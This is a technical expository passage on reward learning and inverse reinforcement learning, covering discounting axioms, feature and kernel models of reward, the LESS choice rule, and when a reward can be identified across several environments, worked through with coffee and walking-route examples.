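These axioms guarantee a utility for every complete history. An interpreter can turn the utilities into rewards by setting each step's reward to the utility it adds. But the reward for a cup of coffee may then depend on everything that came before it, so the interpreter can't infer the reward for Tuesday's cup from the reward for Monday's.

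A fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes this dependence. For any single step t, consisting of an observation and an action, and any two histories A and B, it requires her preference for "t, then A" over "t, then B" to be γ(t) times as strong as her preference for A over B, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. We can express this without assuming that strengths of preference are numbers, by requiring her to be indifferent between two gambles. One gives "t, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise B, and the other gives "t, then B" with the same probability and otherwise A.

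For our drinker, coffee at once is worth 10 and tea at once is worth 6. Walking to the café for coffee was worth 8, because of the walk and the delay, and walking there for tea is likewise worth −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. The difference between the two walks is 3.6, which is 0.9 times the original difference of 4. In the gambles, the probability of the walk is 1/1.9, or about 0.53. A gamble between coffee after a walk and tea at once is worth (8 + 0.9 × 6)/1.9 ≈ 7.05. A gamble between tea after a walk and coffee at once is worth (4.4 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9, which is the same.

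The main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are rewards r and discounts γ such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where the empty history has a utility of 0. The reward depends only on the current step, and is unique except that we can multiply all the rewards by the same positive number. If γ(t) is above zero, putting the same step before two histories never changes which of them she prefers. Since this is true of every step, no past can reverse her ranking of possible futures. An interpreter who learns that ranking after one past can apply it after all the others.

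The fifth axiom is a strong requirement. Someone who likes variety may prefer tea the morning after coffee and coffee the morning after tea, which violates the axiom. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* discusses a case with the same structure, in which a policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in two states. Someone who dislikes variation in her total winnings can also violate the axiom, because she may choose a prize of 0 after winning 1 and a prize of 1 after winning 0.

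The interpreter can resolve the variety case by including yesterday's drink in what she observes, so that "coffee after tea" and "coffee after coffee" can have different rewards. This finer description links fewer of the drinker's choices to each other, as timed outcomes did for the traveller.

### Shared features

Exact sameness is of little use to a robot carrying coffee around a kitchen, since its arm will hardly ever be in the same position twice. Researchers usually describe each state by a few *features*, which are measured properties such as the cup's distance from a laptop or its height above the table. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum,

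R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …,

where each φ is a feature and each θ is its weight. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) still models users' rewards in this way, with features that either a designer has written or a program has learned.

If reward is a weighted sum of features, two states with the same feature values must have the same reward, however much they differ otherwise. Each feature must also have the same weight in every state. If moving the cup ten centimetres further from the laptop is worth 2 points near the table, it is worth 2 points near the ceiling and in every other kitchen. With three features, the interpreter has only three weights to estimate, even if there are a million states.

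*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes three ways the list of features can be wrong. It can omit a relevant feature, include an irrelevant one, or describe a feature at the wrong level of abstraction, so that a robot that tracks only laptops will carry coffee over a phone. In the paper's system, a user can say "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and a language model then adds a feature for laptops, broadens it to electronics and drops a feature for a bowl that no longer matters.

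One of its comparisons is with a method that can only add features. In grid navigation tests scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), this method got 1.00 when the robot's list lacked a feature, but only 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow.

Even a correct list of features may not be enough, because a weighted sum counts each feature separately. Suppose a driver likes to go fast on an empty road but slowly near the police. If the features are speed and distance from the police, higher speed raises the weighted sum either at every distance or at none, so no choice of weights represents this driver. The interpreter could add a feature for driving fast near the police, but he would have to know in advance that the combination matters.

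### Nearby states

A more flexible approach is to treat the rewards of similar states as correlated. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, do this with a *Gaussian process*, which assigns a joint normal distribution to the rewards of all the states. A function called a *kernel* gives the covariance between the rewards of any two states from their features x and y:

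k(x, y) = β exp(−½ Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²).

Here β sets how widely rewards vary, and λᵢ sets how much a difference in feature i matters. Suppose there is one feature, with λ = 1. The rewards of two states that differ by one unit have a correlation of e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. At three units, the correlation is about 0.01. If the interpreter knows that one state has a reward of 10, and would otherwise guess 0 for every state, the best estimate is about 6.1 for a state one unit away and 0.1 for a state three units away.

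The kernel makes large differences in reward between similar states improbable but not impossible, so strong evidence can still support such differences. It forces two states to have the same reward only if they differ solely in features with λ = 0. The reward can also rise with speed on an empty road and fall with speed near the police.

Levine and colleagues' method estimates both the rewards and the λs from the demonstrations, balancing the simplicity of the reward against how well it explains the expert's actions. Behaviour therefore helps determine which differences count, though the modeller still supplies the list of features.

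One test used a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward was positive both within three cells of one colour and within two cells of another, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. Other colours were distractions. Levine and colleagues recovered rewards from 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, and these rewards led to behaviour about as good as the true reward did. They also moved the objects and checked whether the learned rewards still worked.

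In a driving simulator with a rule about speeding near the police, their method was only modestly better than earlier ones on the original roads when the features were discrete, but much better on new roads. The older methods had found a reward that fitted the original roads but was not expressed in the right features, and this showed when the roads changed. The researchers acknowledge that they chose tasks that weighted sums handle badly, and they would expect an older method to do about as well if the user already knew features whose weighted sum gives the true reward.

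### Three routes to the station

Similarity between options also affects how an observer should interpret a choice, even if the rewards are fixed. Suppose a walker has three equally good routes to the station. Two cross the park on paths a few metres apart, and the third follows the canal. The exponential rule that allowed for the drinker's slips, with α set to 1, gives each route a probability of 1/3. If the park had only one path, the canal route would have a probability of 1/2. It seems odd that adding a nearly identical path through the park should make the walker so much less likely to take the canal. Decision theorists call this the *duplicates problem*.

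Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a rule called LESS that divides each route's exponential weight by its *density*, the total similarity between that route and all the available routes, including itself:

P(route) ∝ e^R(route) / density(route).

If the two park paths count as identical and the canal as completely different, the densities are 2, 2 and 1. With equal rewards, the weights are in the ratio ½ : ½ : 1, so the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the paths are only 0.8 similar, the densities are 1.8, 1.8 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. In practice, LESS measures similarity with a bell-shaped function of the distance between the routes' features, much like the kernel above.

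The two rules lead to different conclusions from the same behaviour. Suppose the walker takes the canal on half her walks. Under the exponential rule, its reward to her must exceed that of either path by ln 2, or about 0.69. Under LESS with identical paths, she likes all three routes equally. If she instead takes the canal on a third of her walks, she is indifferent under the exponential rule but prefers the park by 0.69 under LESS.

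The same choice can also be stronger evidence under one rule than the other. Suppose the walker is either indifferent or a canal-lover, for whom the canal's exponential weight is four times that of each path. Under the exponential rule, an indifferent walker takes the canal with probability 1/3 and a canal-lover with probability 2/3, so seeing her take it doubles the odds that she is a canal-lover. Under LESS, the probabilities are 1/2 and 4/5, so the odds rise only 1.6-fold.

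Now suppose she is either indifferent or a park-lover, with the weights reversed, and takes one of the park paths. The exponential rule gives that path a probability of 1/3 if she is indifferent and 4/9 if she is a park-lover, so her choice raises the odds that she is a park-lover by a factor of 1.33. LESS gives 1/4 and 2/5, a factor of 1.6 again. Choosing the park and choosing the canal are therefore equally informative under LESS, while under the exponential rule, choosing whichever option has fewer near-copies is more informative.

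LESS makes routes with the same features share the probability that a single route would have had. Unlike a kernel, it doesn't require similar routes to have similar rewards, though their rewards can still be equal for other reasons, such as when the reward depends only on those features.

### Testing LESS

Bobu and colleagues tested the rule in a web experiment much like the walker's problem. They excluded three of the 80 participants for failing an attention check. One group chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and an equally long path to the right, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group, of 37 people, had two additional paths on the right, and 41 per cent went left. Bobu and colleagues estimated how much people liked each side from the first group's choices. From these estimates, the exponential rule predicted that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, and LESS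 predicted 47.5 per cent.

The result differed significantly from the exponential rule's prediction but not from that of LESS. With only 37 participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that LESS is accurate. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither rule predicted.

The researchers used simulations to test whether a better model of choice would lead to better inferences about preferences. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations with each rule and tried to recover the reward behind them. LESS and the exponential rule were each more accurate than the other on demonstrations they had generated themselves. The advantage of LESS therefore depends on people choosing roughly as it describes, and the web experiment is the main evidence that they do.

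A third study had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. They kept the mug close to the table in one task, away from a laptop in another and away from their own bodies in a third. Nobody could list every path the arm might have taken, so the researchers compared each demonstration with random samples of 10 to 1,000 alternatives and checked how much the inferred preferences varied between samples. In the laptop task, the preferences inferred by LESS varied significantly less than those inferred by the other rule with samples of up to 100, and about equally with 300 or more.

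When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations for a task, the exponential rule gave more consistent results. They suggest that a few demonstrations with unusual features dominated the results every time. That would make the results consistent but not necessarily accurate, and the study could not measure accuracy because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

### The agent's own sense of similarity

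In the approaches described so far, the modeller chooses the features that determine similarity. *Case-based decision theory* tries to recover the agent's own measure of similarity from her choices. *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) illustrates reasoning from similar past cases with a market analyst who had to predict what American shares would do when trading resumed after the attacks of September 2001. He forecast a fall of seven per cent because shares had fallen after similar attacks, notably Pearl Harbor.

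A *case* in this theory consists of a problem, the act someone chose and the outcome. In an earlier version by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the agent values an act by adding up its past payoffs, each multiplied by the similarity between that past problem and the present one. Suppose our drinker is in an unfamiliar café and remembers two others, one at a station and one in a village. We ask her to imagine two drinks she has ordered in both. The first gave her a utility of 10 at the station and 0 in the village, and the second gave 0 at the station and 5 in the village. If past experience is all she has to go on and she is indifferent between the drinks, then

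10 × s(station) = 5 × s(village),

so she treats the new café as twice as similar to the village café as to the station one. More comparisons would reveal how she weighs every other café she remembers.

If an act has led to the same outcome 100 times, another 100 such cases add very little to an agent's confidence, but simple addition would count them as heavily as the first 100. Gilboa and colleagues therefore measure the similarity of the present problem to a whole set of past problems. They also let the agent combine cases with general theories, and set out axioms under which her preferences reveal her similarity function, her confidence in each theory, the relative weight of cases and theories, and her utilities.

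This generality requires much more information. With ten past problems, the additive version has ten similarities to estimate, while assigning a separate number to every non-empty set of problems could require up to 1,023. The comparisons also involve payoffs that the agent never received, so an observer would hardly ever find them in a record of what she did.

Even a complete answer would describe what she expects rather than what she likes. She may treat two cafés as equally good guides to the coffee in a third, yet much prefer sitting in one of them. An interpreter could use her similarity function to predict how a bad cup in one café will affect her orders elsewhere, but would need a separate measure to infer how much she would enjoy a new drink.

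### When the measure is wrong

A measure of similarity can transfer a preference to a situation that the agent sees as importantly different. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has watched someone pack a paintbrush for an art class. Given a set of new objects, the robot applies the reward it learned for the paintbrush to the most similar one. It packs a dish scrubber if it compares the objects' appearance and a toothbrush if it compares their names, but the person wanted it to pack modelling clay.

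The right measure of similarity depends on the person's purpose. Clay and a sketchbook are similar to a paintbrush if she is packing art supplies, but not if she is setting aside things to paint with. So the interpreter seems to need to know her preferences before he can choose the measure he will use to infer them. Broome's rule has the same difficulty, except that here differences come in degrees.

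Amin and colleagues first infer the person's purpose. A language model compares her demonstrations with other behaviour in the same scenes and writes a short description of what she is trying to do. It then uses the description to match new objects to familiar ones. In simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, the researchers measured how often each method correctly predicted which of two courses of action the person would prefer. Theirs improved on the next best method by 20 per cent in tasks that involved packing a bag or filling a drawer, and by 7 per cent in two simpler tasks.

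Methods based on appearance or names did badly even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the best possible similarity cut-off. A stricter cut-off can exclude the toothbrush, but it also excludes the clay if clay is even less similar to a paintbrush by that measure.

The improvement is encouraging, but the researchers wrote down the purposes in advance and used them to decide which answers were correct. The tests therefore show that the language model's concept of art supplies largely matched theirs. An individual user may mean something narrower, and Amin and colleagues warn that the model can describe a purpose too broadly or too specifically.

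They also prove that the error from matching objects is limited by how dissimilar the objects are, provided that the reward changes smoothly with dissimilarity. In their implementation, objects either match completely or not at all, so when the model matches clay to a paintbrush, the theorem implies no error. This is only because matching them assumes that the person values them equally.

A finer measure avoids merging things that people distinguish, but it can leave disagreements that no reward explains. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study this problem in language models trained on many people's judgements of which of two responses is better. In their example, two-thirds of judgements favour response 1 over response 2, two-thirds favour 2 over 3, and two-thirds favour 3 over 1.

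If responses 1 and 3 have the same description, they must have the same reward, so the model predicts an even split where people favour 3 by two to one. If all three have different descriptions, each can have its own reward, but no set of rewards fits. Under the exponential rule, each two-thirds majority requires the winner's reward to be ln 2 higher than the loser's. These differences would add up to 3 ln 2 around the circle, but they must add up to zero.

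Dong and colleagues divide a model's total error into error from merging responses and error from cycles, and argue that a finer description reduces the first but increases the second. In this example, though, the total is the same with either description, because the model does best by giving all three responses the same reward. A model can ignore the extra detail in a finer description, so its best fit to the judgements should be at least as good. Dong and colleagues often found the lowest error at an intermediate level of detail, presumably because of how they fitted the rewards. Their cycles also come from pooling different people's judgements. One person with transitive preferences would produce them only by mistake.

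### Asking people what is similar

Another option is to ask people directly. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show someone three movements of a robot arm and ask which two are most similar. A program represents each movement as a point and adjusts the points until the two similar movements are closer to each other than either is to the third, by some margin. The answers show which features of a movement matter to the person, but not which movements they prefer. For example, two movements that keep a cup far from a laptop count as similar whether the person wants the cup far away or close by. People with opposite preferences can therefore share the same similarity measure, and each needs to provide only enough further choices to determine their own reward.

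In simulations with a robot arm, 100 answers were too few for the method to improve on an untrained program, but with 1,000 it beat all the alternatives. The researchers then collected 100 answers from each of ten people. The measure learned from these answers was twice as good as an untrained program's at recovering the features the researchers had in mind, and it predicted participants' preferences significantly better. It did about as well for a participant whose similarity judgements the researchers had left out, which suggests that people can share the work of training it.

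However, the researchers had told participants which two features to consider, the arm's height above the table and its distance from the laptop. Some participants also found it hard to weigh one feature against the other. Suppose one movement is high and far from the laptop, a second is high and near it, and a third is low and far from it. The first resembles the second in height and the third in distance, so to judge which it resembles more, a person has to decide which feature is more important.

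*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) simulates people who call two states equivalent if the value they are comparing differs by no more than 0.01. This was the coarsest of three candidate thresholds, and the researchers thought it the most realistic.

Any such threshold creates a problem for an interpreter who takes "equivalent" to mean "the same". If three states have feature values of 0, 0.008 and 0.016, each is equivalent to the next, but the first and last are not equivalent. A long enough chain of such steps can join a value of 0 to a value of 1, and if equivalent states had to have equal rewards, every state in the chain would have the same reward. An interpreter can avoid this by treating the judgements as evidence of closeness and using a kernel, so that the correlation between two states' rewards falls as they get further apart along the chain.

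## Using one reward function across several environments

An interpreter can also learn about an agent's reward by keeping her states and actions the same and changing where the actions lead. If a diversion makes both of a walker's routes end at the same place, her choice between them can no longer depend on where she will end up. To combine this evidence with her earlier choices, the interpreter must assume that one reward function explains her behaviour before and during the diversion.

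Economists made the same assumption when they predicted how Danish households would respond to a lower car tax. To see how much this assumption adds, suppose the interpreter knows the agent's planner, since not knowing it creates a further ambiguity. Suppose also that the agent's reward depends only on her current state and action, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* allows under its five axioms.

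### What one environment leaves open

Ng and Russell showed that a great deal of ambiguity remains even if the interpreter knows that the agent acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R list the reward of each state, and let γ be the factor by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy π, and Pₐ gives the same probabilities if she takes action a everywhere. Her policy is optimal exactly when every action a satisfies

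(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state onwards. So in every state, her action must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would reach.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all these inequalities, because it makes every action equally good. Adding environments doesn't rule it out, since it fits any behaviour in those too. The interpreter has to exclude it by assumption, as economists do when they assume that shoppers always want more.

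Amin and Singh call this ambiguity, and the choice of unit and zero point, *representational*. They call any other ambiguity *experimental*, because observing the agent in another environment could remove it. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on some of these paths. In a maze with different walls, the agent heads for y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If its discount factor is 0.8 per step and it values no other square, y's reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of x's.

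### Calculating rewards from choice probabilities

Optimal choices show which action is best but not by how much. An agent who sometimes takes worse actions can reveal more, provided the interpreter knows how the probability of an action depends on its value. Suppose the agent receives, at each step, her reward plus λ times the *entropy* of her choice probabilities. Entropy is zero if she always takes the same action and highest if she takes all actions equally often, so λ measures how much she values varying her choices. Researchers call such an agent *entropy-regularised*.

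The reward for taking action a in state s is r(s,a), and the probability that she takes it is π(a|s). The value of state s, v(s), is the total discounted reward and entropy bonus she can expect from s onwards. Taking a in s is therefore worth r(s,a) + γE[v(s')], where s' is the state she reaches next and E[v(s')] is its average value given s and a.

Her best policy takes each action with probability proportional to e raised to this worth divided by λ. This is the exponential rule that allowed for the drinker's slips, with α equal to 1/λ. Dividing by the sum over all actions turns these weights into probabilities, and that sum equals e^(v(s)/λ). So

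π(a|s) = exp((r(s,a) + γE[v(s')] − v(s)) / λ).

Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

An observer who watches for long enough can estimate π from how often the agent takes each action and the transition probabilities from where the actions lead, but never sees v. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the observer can choose any v, calculate r from the formula, and get a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly.

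To see why, we can substitute the calculated r into the worth of an action, which gives λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The action's exponential weight is then π(a|s) × e^(v(s)/λ). The probabilities add up to 1, so the weights in state s add up to e^(v(s)/λ), as they must if v is the agent's value function. Dividing each weight by this sum gives back the observed π. Cao and colleagues also show that v is the only value function for this r when γ is below 1.

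Counting leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so each state provides only k − 1 independent numbers, or n(k − 1) in total. This leaves n unknowns, one for each state's value.

### Two routes and a diversion

Suppose λ is 1 and γ is 0.9. A walker leaves home either through the park (action a), which brings her to a café, or along the road (action b), which brings her to a library. She stays wherever she arrives. She takes each route half the time, so the two must be worth the same:

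r(a) + 0.9 v(café) = r(b) + 0.9 v(library).

She may like both walks equally and both places equally, or she may enjoy the park more than the road but the café less than the library. Enjoying a walk more has the same effect on her choices as valuing its destination more, and valuing the destination less can cancel it out, so the observer can't tell how much she likes either one.

Then builders close the end of the road, and a diversion takes people who choose the road to the café too. The value of the café now counts equally for both routes and cancels out. If the walker takes the park 73 per cent of the time, then r(a) − r(b) = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Substituting this into the first equation shows that the library must be worth 1/0.9, or about 1.11, more than the café. The diversion lets the observer work out how she values the library, although nobody could reach the library while the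 diversion was in place.

The following table compares three interpretations that all fit her original choices. Its last column shows what each one implies about someone with the same rewards who discounts each step by 0.5 instead of 0.9.

| Interpretation (values at γ = 0.9) | Takes the park originally | With the diversion | Originally, at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both walks and both places equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
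| Park walk better by 1, library by 1.11 | 50% | 73% | 71% |
| Park walk better by 9, library by 10 | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

The all-zero reward belongs in the first row, because an entropy-regularised agent who gains nothing from any action takes every action equally often. The choices during the diversion are uneven, so they rule this reward out. No choices by a perfectly optimal agent could do so. The observer can also infer the size of the rewards from the choices during the diversion, but only because he knows λ. Doubling λ and every reward and value would leave his predictions unchanged.

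Adding 5 to the rewards of both walks would still not change the walker's behaviour, because the walker has to take one of them and never returns home. Behaviour in the two environments therefore determines the difference in reward between the walks and the difference between the places, but not how the rewards of the walks compare with those of the places.

Changing v is equivalent to *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where Φ assigns any number to each state. If Φ is 10 for the library and 0 elsewhere, the walker gains 9 for taking the road and loses 1 for each step at the library. From home, these changes add up to zero after discounting. Behaviour in one environment therefore doesn't determine Φ, a result that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits partly to a 2002 econometrics paper by Magnac and Thesmar. *Fast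 Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. In that setting, the reward can also vary freely wherever the agent has zero probability of going.

An algorithm still has to return a reward, so it has to resolve the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues point out that many popular methods tacitly treat the value function as constant, as if the agent cared only about the present step. Applying this assumption to the walker's original choices gives the reward in the first row of the table, which reproduces what she did but predicts that she will keep dividing her walks equally during the diversion.

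### When several environments are enough

If the experimenter can arrange any transitions she likes, she needs only a few environments to infer the rewards. Amin and Singh give a method for optimal agents. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the partner. This shows which of each pair it prefers, and she can test all the pairs in a single environment. Repeating the procedure with the winners finds the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. Then, for every other state, she offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and otherwise to the best. Adjusting p until the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

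With 100 states, each knockout takes 7 environments, and 7 more are enough to estimate every reward to within 0.01. In general, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. Amin and Singh admit that few experimenters have this much control, and they also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had 0. Even the best of many estimates from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 points on at least one square.

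An interpreter who can't choose the environments needs a way to check whether the available ones differ enough. For entropy-regularised agents, Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every state and action

has no solutions except those in which w or w̃ is constant. The tildes mark the second environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the idea in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second could change the reward in exactly the same way, the observer could never detect the change. When no such potentials exist, the two policies either determine the reward up to a constant or have no reward in common.

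Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. The reward formula applies in both environments, so for every state and action

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')].

These are linear equations in the 2n unknown values of the n states. Adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so their coefficient matrix has rank at most 2n − 1. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank equals 2n − 1. The walker has three states, so the rank would have to be 5, but it is 4 because the equations also leave the reward level at home undetermined.

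Rolland and colleagues tried the test on 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them passed. So did a grid of 100 squares in which the agent's moves went astray with different probabilities. The grid also passed when the environment stayed the same and the agents had different discount factors. The policies can come from different people, provided they all have the same rewards.

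Two environments can also differ in how much they reveal about the reward function. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that have the same features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but the second leaves a larger set of possible rewards, some of which fail in the first. An interpreter who can observe only one environment should therefore prefer one where the agent faces more varied choices.

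### Variables the agent cannot influence

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if the state includes an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. If the walker gets 20 points on every sunny day regardless of what she does, those points can't affect any of her choices, however much the climate differs between environments.

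For the same reason, the missing information is often unnecessary for prediction. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits an agent's behaviour in two environments would lead to optimal behaviour in a third exactly when watching the agent in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. An interpreter who knows how the third environment works can check this beforehand by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

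One test used a grid where wind pushes the agent around. After four environments with different winds, a fifth added no information. The recovered reward wasn't the true one, but it still gave the right policy for a new wind. The result was similar for a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The rank was 552 when full identification required 799, yet the observer could still predict what the firm would do when the fluctuations were much larger.

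In the firm's case, the same two environments determine the reward exactly if the interpreter also knows that it is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment. This result depends on those being the right features.

The missing information can matter for questions other than prediction. Someone deciding whether to offer the walker a job in a sunnier town would want to know how much she likes sunshine, but he can't infer this from her choices at home. He could infer it from her choices only if she could choose between towns, and then the weather would no longer be exogenous.

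### When a learned reward fails elsewhere

The results so far let the reward depend on the state and action but not on the next state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lets it depend on all three. For entropy-regularised agents, this adds a second kind of ambiguity besides potential shaping. The rewards for the possible results of an action can change in any way that keeps their average the same, and the rewards for results that never happen can be anything.

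The park path, for example, always leads to the café, so an interpretation could set the walker's reward for taking it and arriving at the library at any value, even −1,000, and still fit her choices. If a new signpost sent her to the library by mistake on 1 per cent of her walks through the park, a reward of −1,000 would lower the park's average reward by about 10, and she would almost never go that way.

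Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. If the transitions in two environments differ at all, then whatever behaviour the observer sees in the first, the rewards that fit it include some that disagree as much as possible in the second, on a measure that reflects how rewards rank policies. The problem may be less serious in practice. In the signpost example, the observer could assume that every reward lies between -10 and 10, in which case the unknown reward would change the park's average by at most 0.2. Skalse and colleagues note that their own strong result about transfer no longer holds if rewards can't depend on the next state.

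Changing the discount factor causes problems even without this dependence. In the third row of the table, the road gives 9 points less than the park, and the library gives 1 point per step, for a total value of 10. If the walker becomes slightly more patient, with γ at 0.95, the library's value rises to 20. The road is then worth −9 + 0.95 × 20 = 10 more than the park, so she would take it almost every time. Under the first row's interpretation, she would still take it half the time. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor can have this effect, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

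These negative results concern rewards learned in a single environment. The walker's choices during the diversion rule out the interpretations in the first and third rows, so it would no longer matter that those two differ about a more patient walker. The results therefore don't weaken the case for combining environments, and arguably strengthen it.

Optimal agents leave more ambiguity about their reward function than entropy-regularised ones do. If the walker always chooses the park over the road, the park may be better by 0.01 or by 100, so the observer can't tell how much the road would have to improve for her to switch.

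### Limited data

In practice, the observer has to estimate the agent's policy from a limited number of choices. Cao and colleagues warn that if two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

Suppose the diversion applies only 5 per cent of the time, and the walker doesn't know in advance when it will. If the second row of the table is correct, she takes the park 51.2 per cent of the time instead of 50. In principle, this small change is enough to calculate the whole reward gap between the walks. But with 400 walks in each environment, the standard error of the estimated gap would be about 2.8, nearly three times the gap. If the diversion always applied, the standard error would be about 0.11.

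The observer may also have to estimate the transitions, and a small error in the estimate can make two environments seem different enough to identify the reward when they aren't. Rolland and colleagues calculate a safety margin for their rank test to account for this error. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many observations.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for finite data from a single environment. The method uses least squares to select one of the rewards compatible with the agent's behaviour, and the estimate gets closer to that reward with more data. The selected reward may still differ from the agent's true reward, and more data from the same environment would not correct this.

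Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments to make the best use of demonstrations, which are hard to collect. Their method first cycles through all the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then concentrates on those that most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. They prove a bound on the data needed for the reward to transfer, with a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In their experiments, the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

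Sometimes the observer can create the different environments itself. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a learner that plays against the agent it is observing, so each strategy the learner adopts gives that agent a different environment. The learner tries to recover only the strategically relevant part of the agent's reward, rather than the exact reward.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine several imperfect demonstrators instead. The interpreter states in advance how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible total. This limits the rewards that could explain that person's behaviour, and the interpreter keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Suppose the road and the park lead to the same place. If one person takes the road and loses at most 0.5, the park can be better by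 at most 0.5. If another takes the park and loses at most 0.2, the road can be better by at most 0.2. A third who takes the road and loses at most 1 rules out no further rewards. Kim and colleagues characterise exactly when a new demonstrator narrows the set of remaining rewards. They also show that good coverage of the possible behaviour can make up for the lack of a near-optimal demonstrator. However, the all-zero reward always satisfies every limit, because it gives all behaviour the same total.

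### Small errors in the assumed planner

All these calculations rely on the observer's model of how the agent chooses. Skalse and Abate examine which errors in this model are harmless. Their observer assumes that the probability of an action depends exponentially on its value under an optimal policy, a rule similar to the entropy-regularised one. A lenient standard requires only that the inferred reward have the same optimal policies as the true one in the environment where the observer learned it. The inferred reward meets this standard if the agent gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. A stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all other policies correctly too. The observer can then be wrong about how random the agent is, but about nothing else in how it chooses.

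The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a walker takes the best 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. An observer using the exponential rule will correctly identify the best route but infer that the other two are equally good. If the best route closes, the observer will have no reason to recommend the second over the third.

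An observer who assumes the agent is always optimal has no such margin for error. Skalse and Abate prove that this assumption fails even the lenient standard, whichever other model actually describes the agent's choices.

### If the reward changes with the environment

The most important assumption is that the reward stays the same. Suppose the walker likes the two walks equally and the two places equally, but noise from the building work reduces the road's reward by 1. She again takes the park 73 per cent of the time during the diversion. An observer who assumes a fixed reward will conclude that she has always preferred the park, and that she values the library 1.11 more than the café. If someone offers her a lift to either place, the observer will expect her to choose the library 73 per cent of the time, although she is indifferent.

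The observer could not detect this mistake from the data, because he has two choice frequencies and two unknown gaps, so some fixed reward fits whatever the walker does. A third environment could reveal it. Suppose the builders leave and the council reroutes the paths, so that the park leads to the library and the road to the café. He should now expect her to take the park 88 per cent of the time, because he thinks she prefers both the walk and the destination. If she takes it half the time, no single reward fits all three environments.

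Larger problems can provide many such checks with only two environments. With 18 states and 5 actions, each policy has 72 independent probabilities, so the pair has 144. A shared reward has only 89 adjustable numbers, excluding the constant, so the two policies must satisfy 55 conditions. Policies from unrelated rewards would almost certainly violate some of them.

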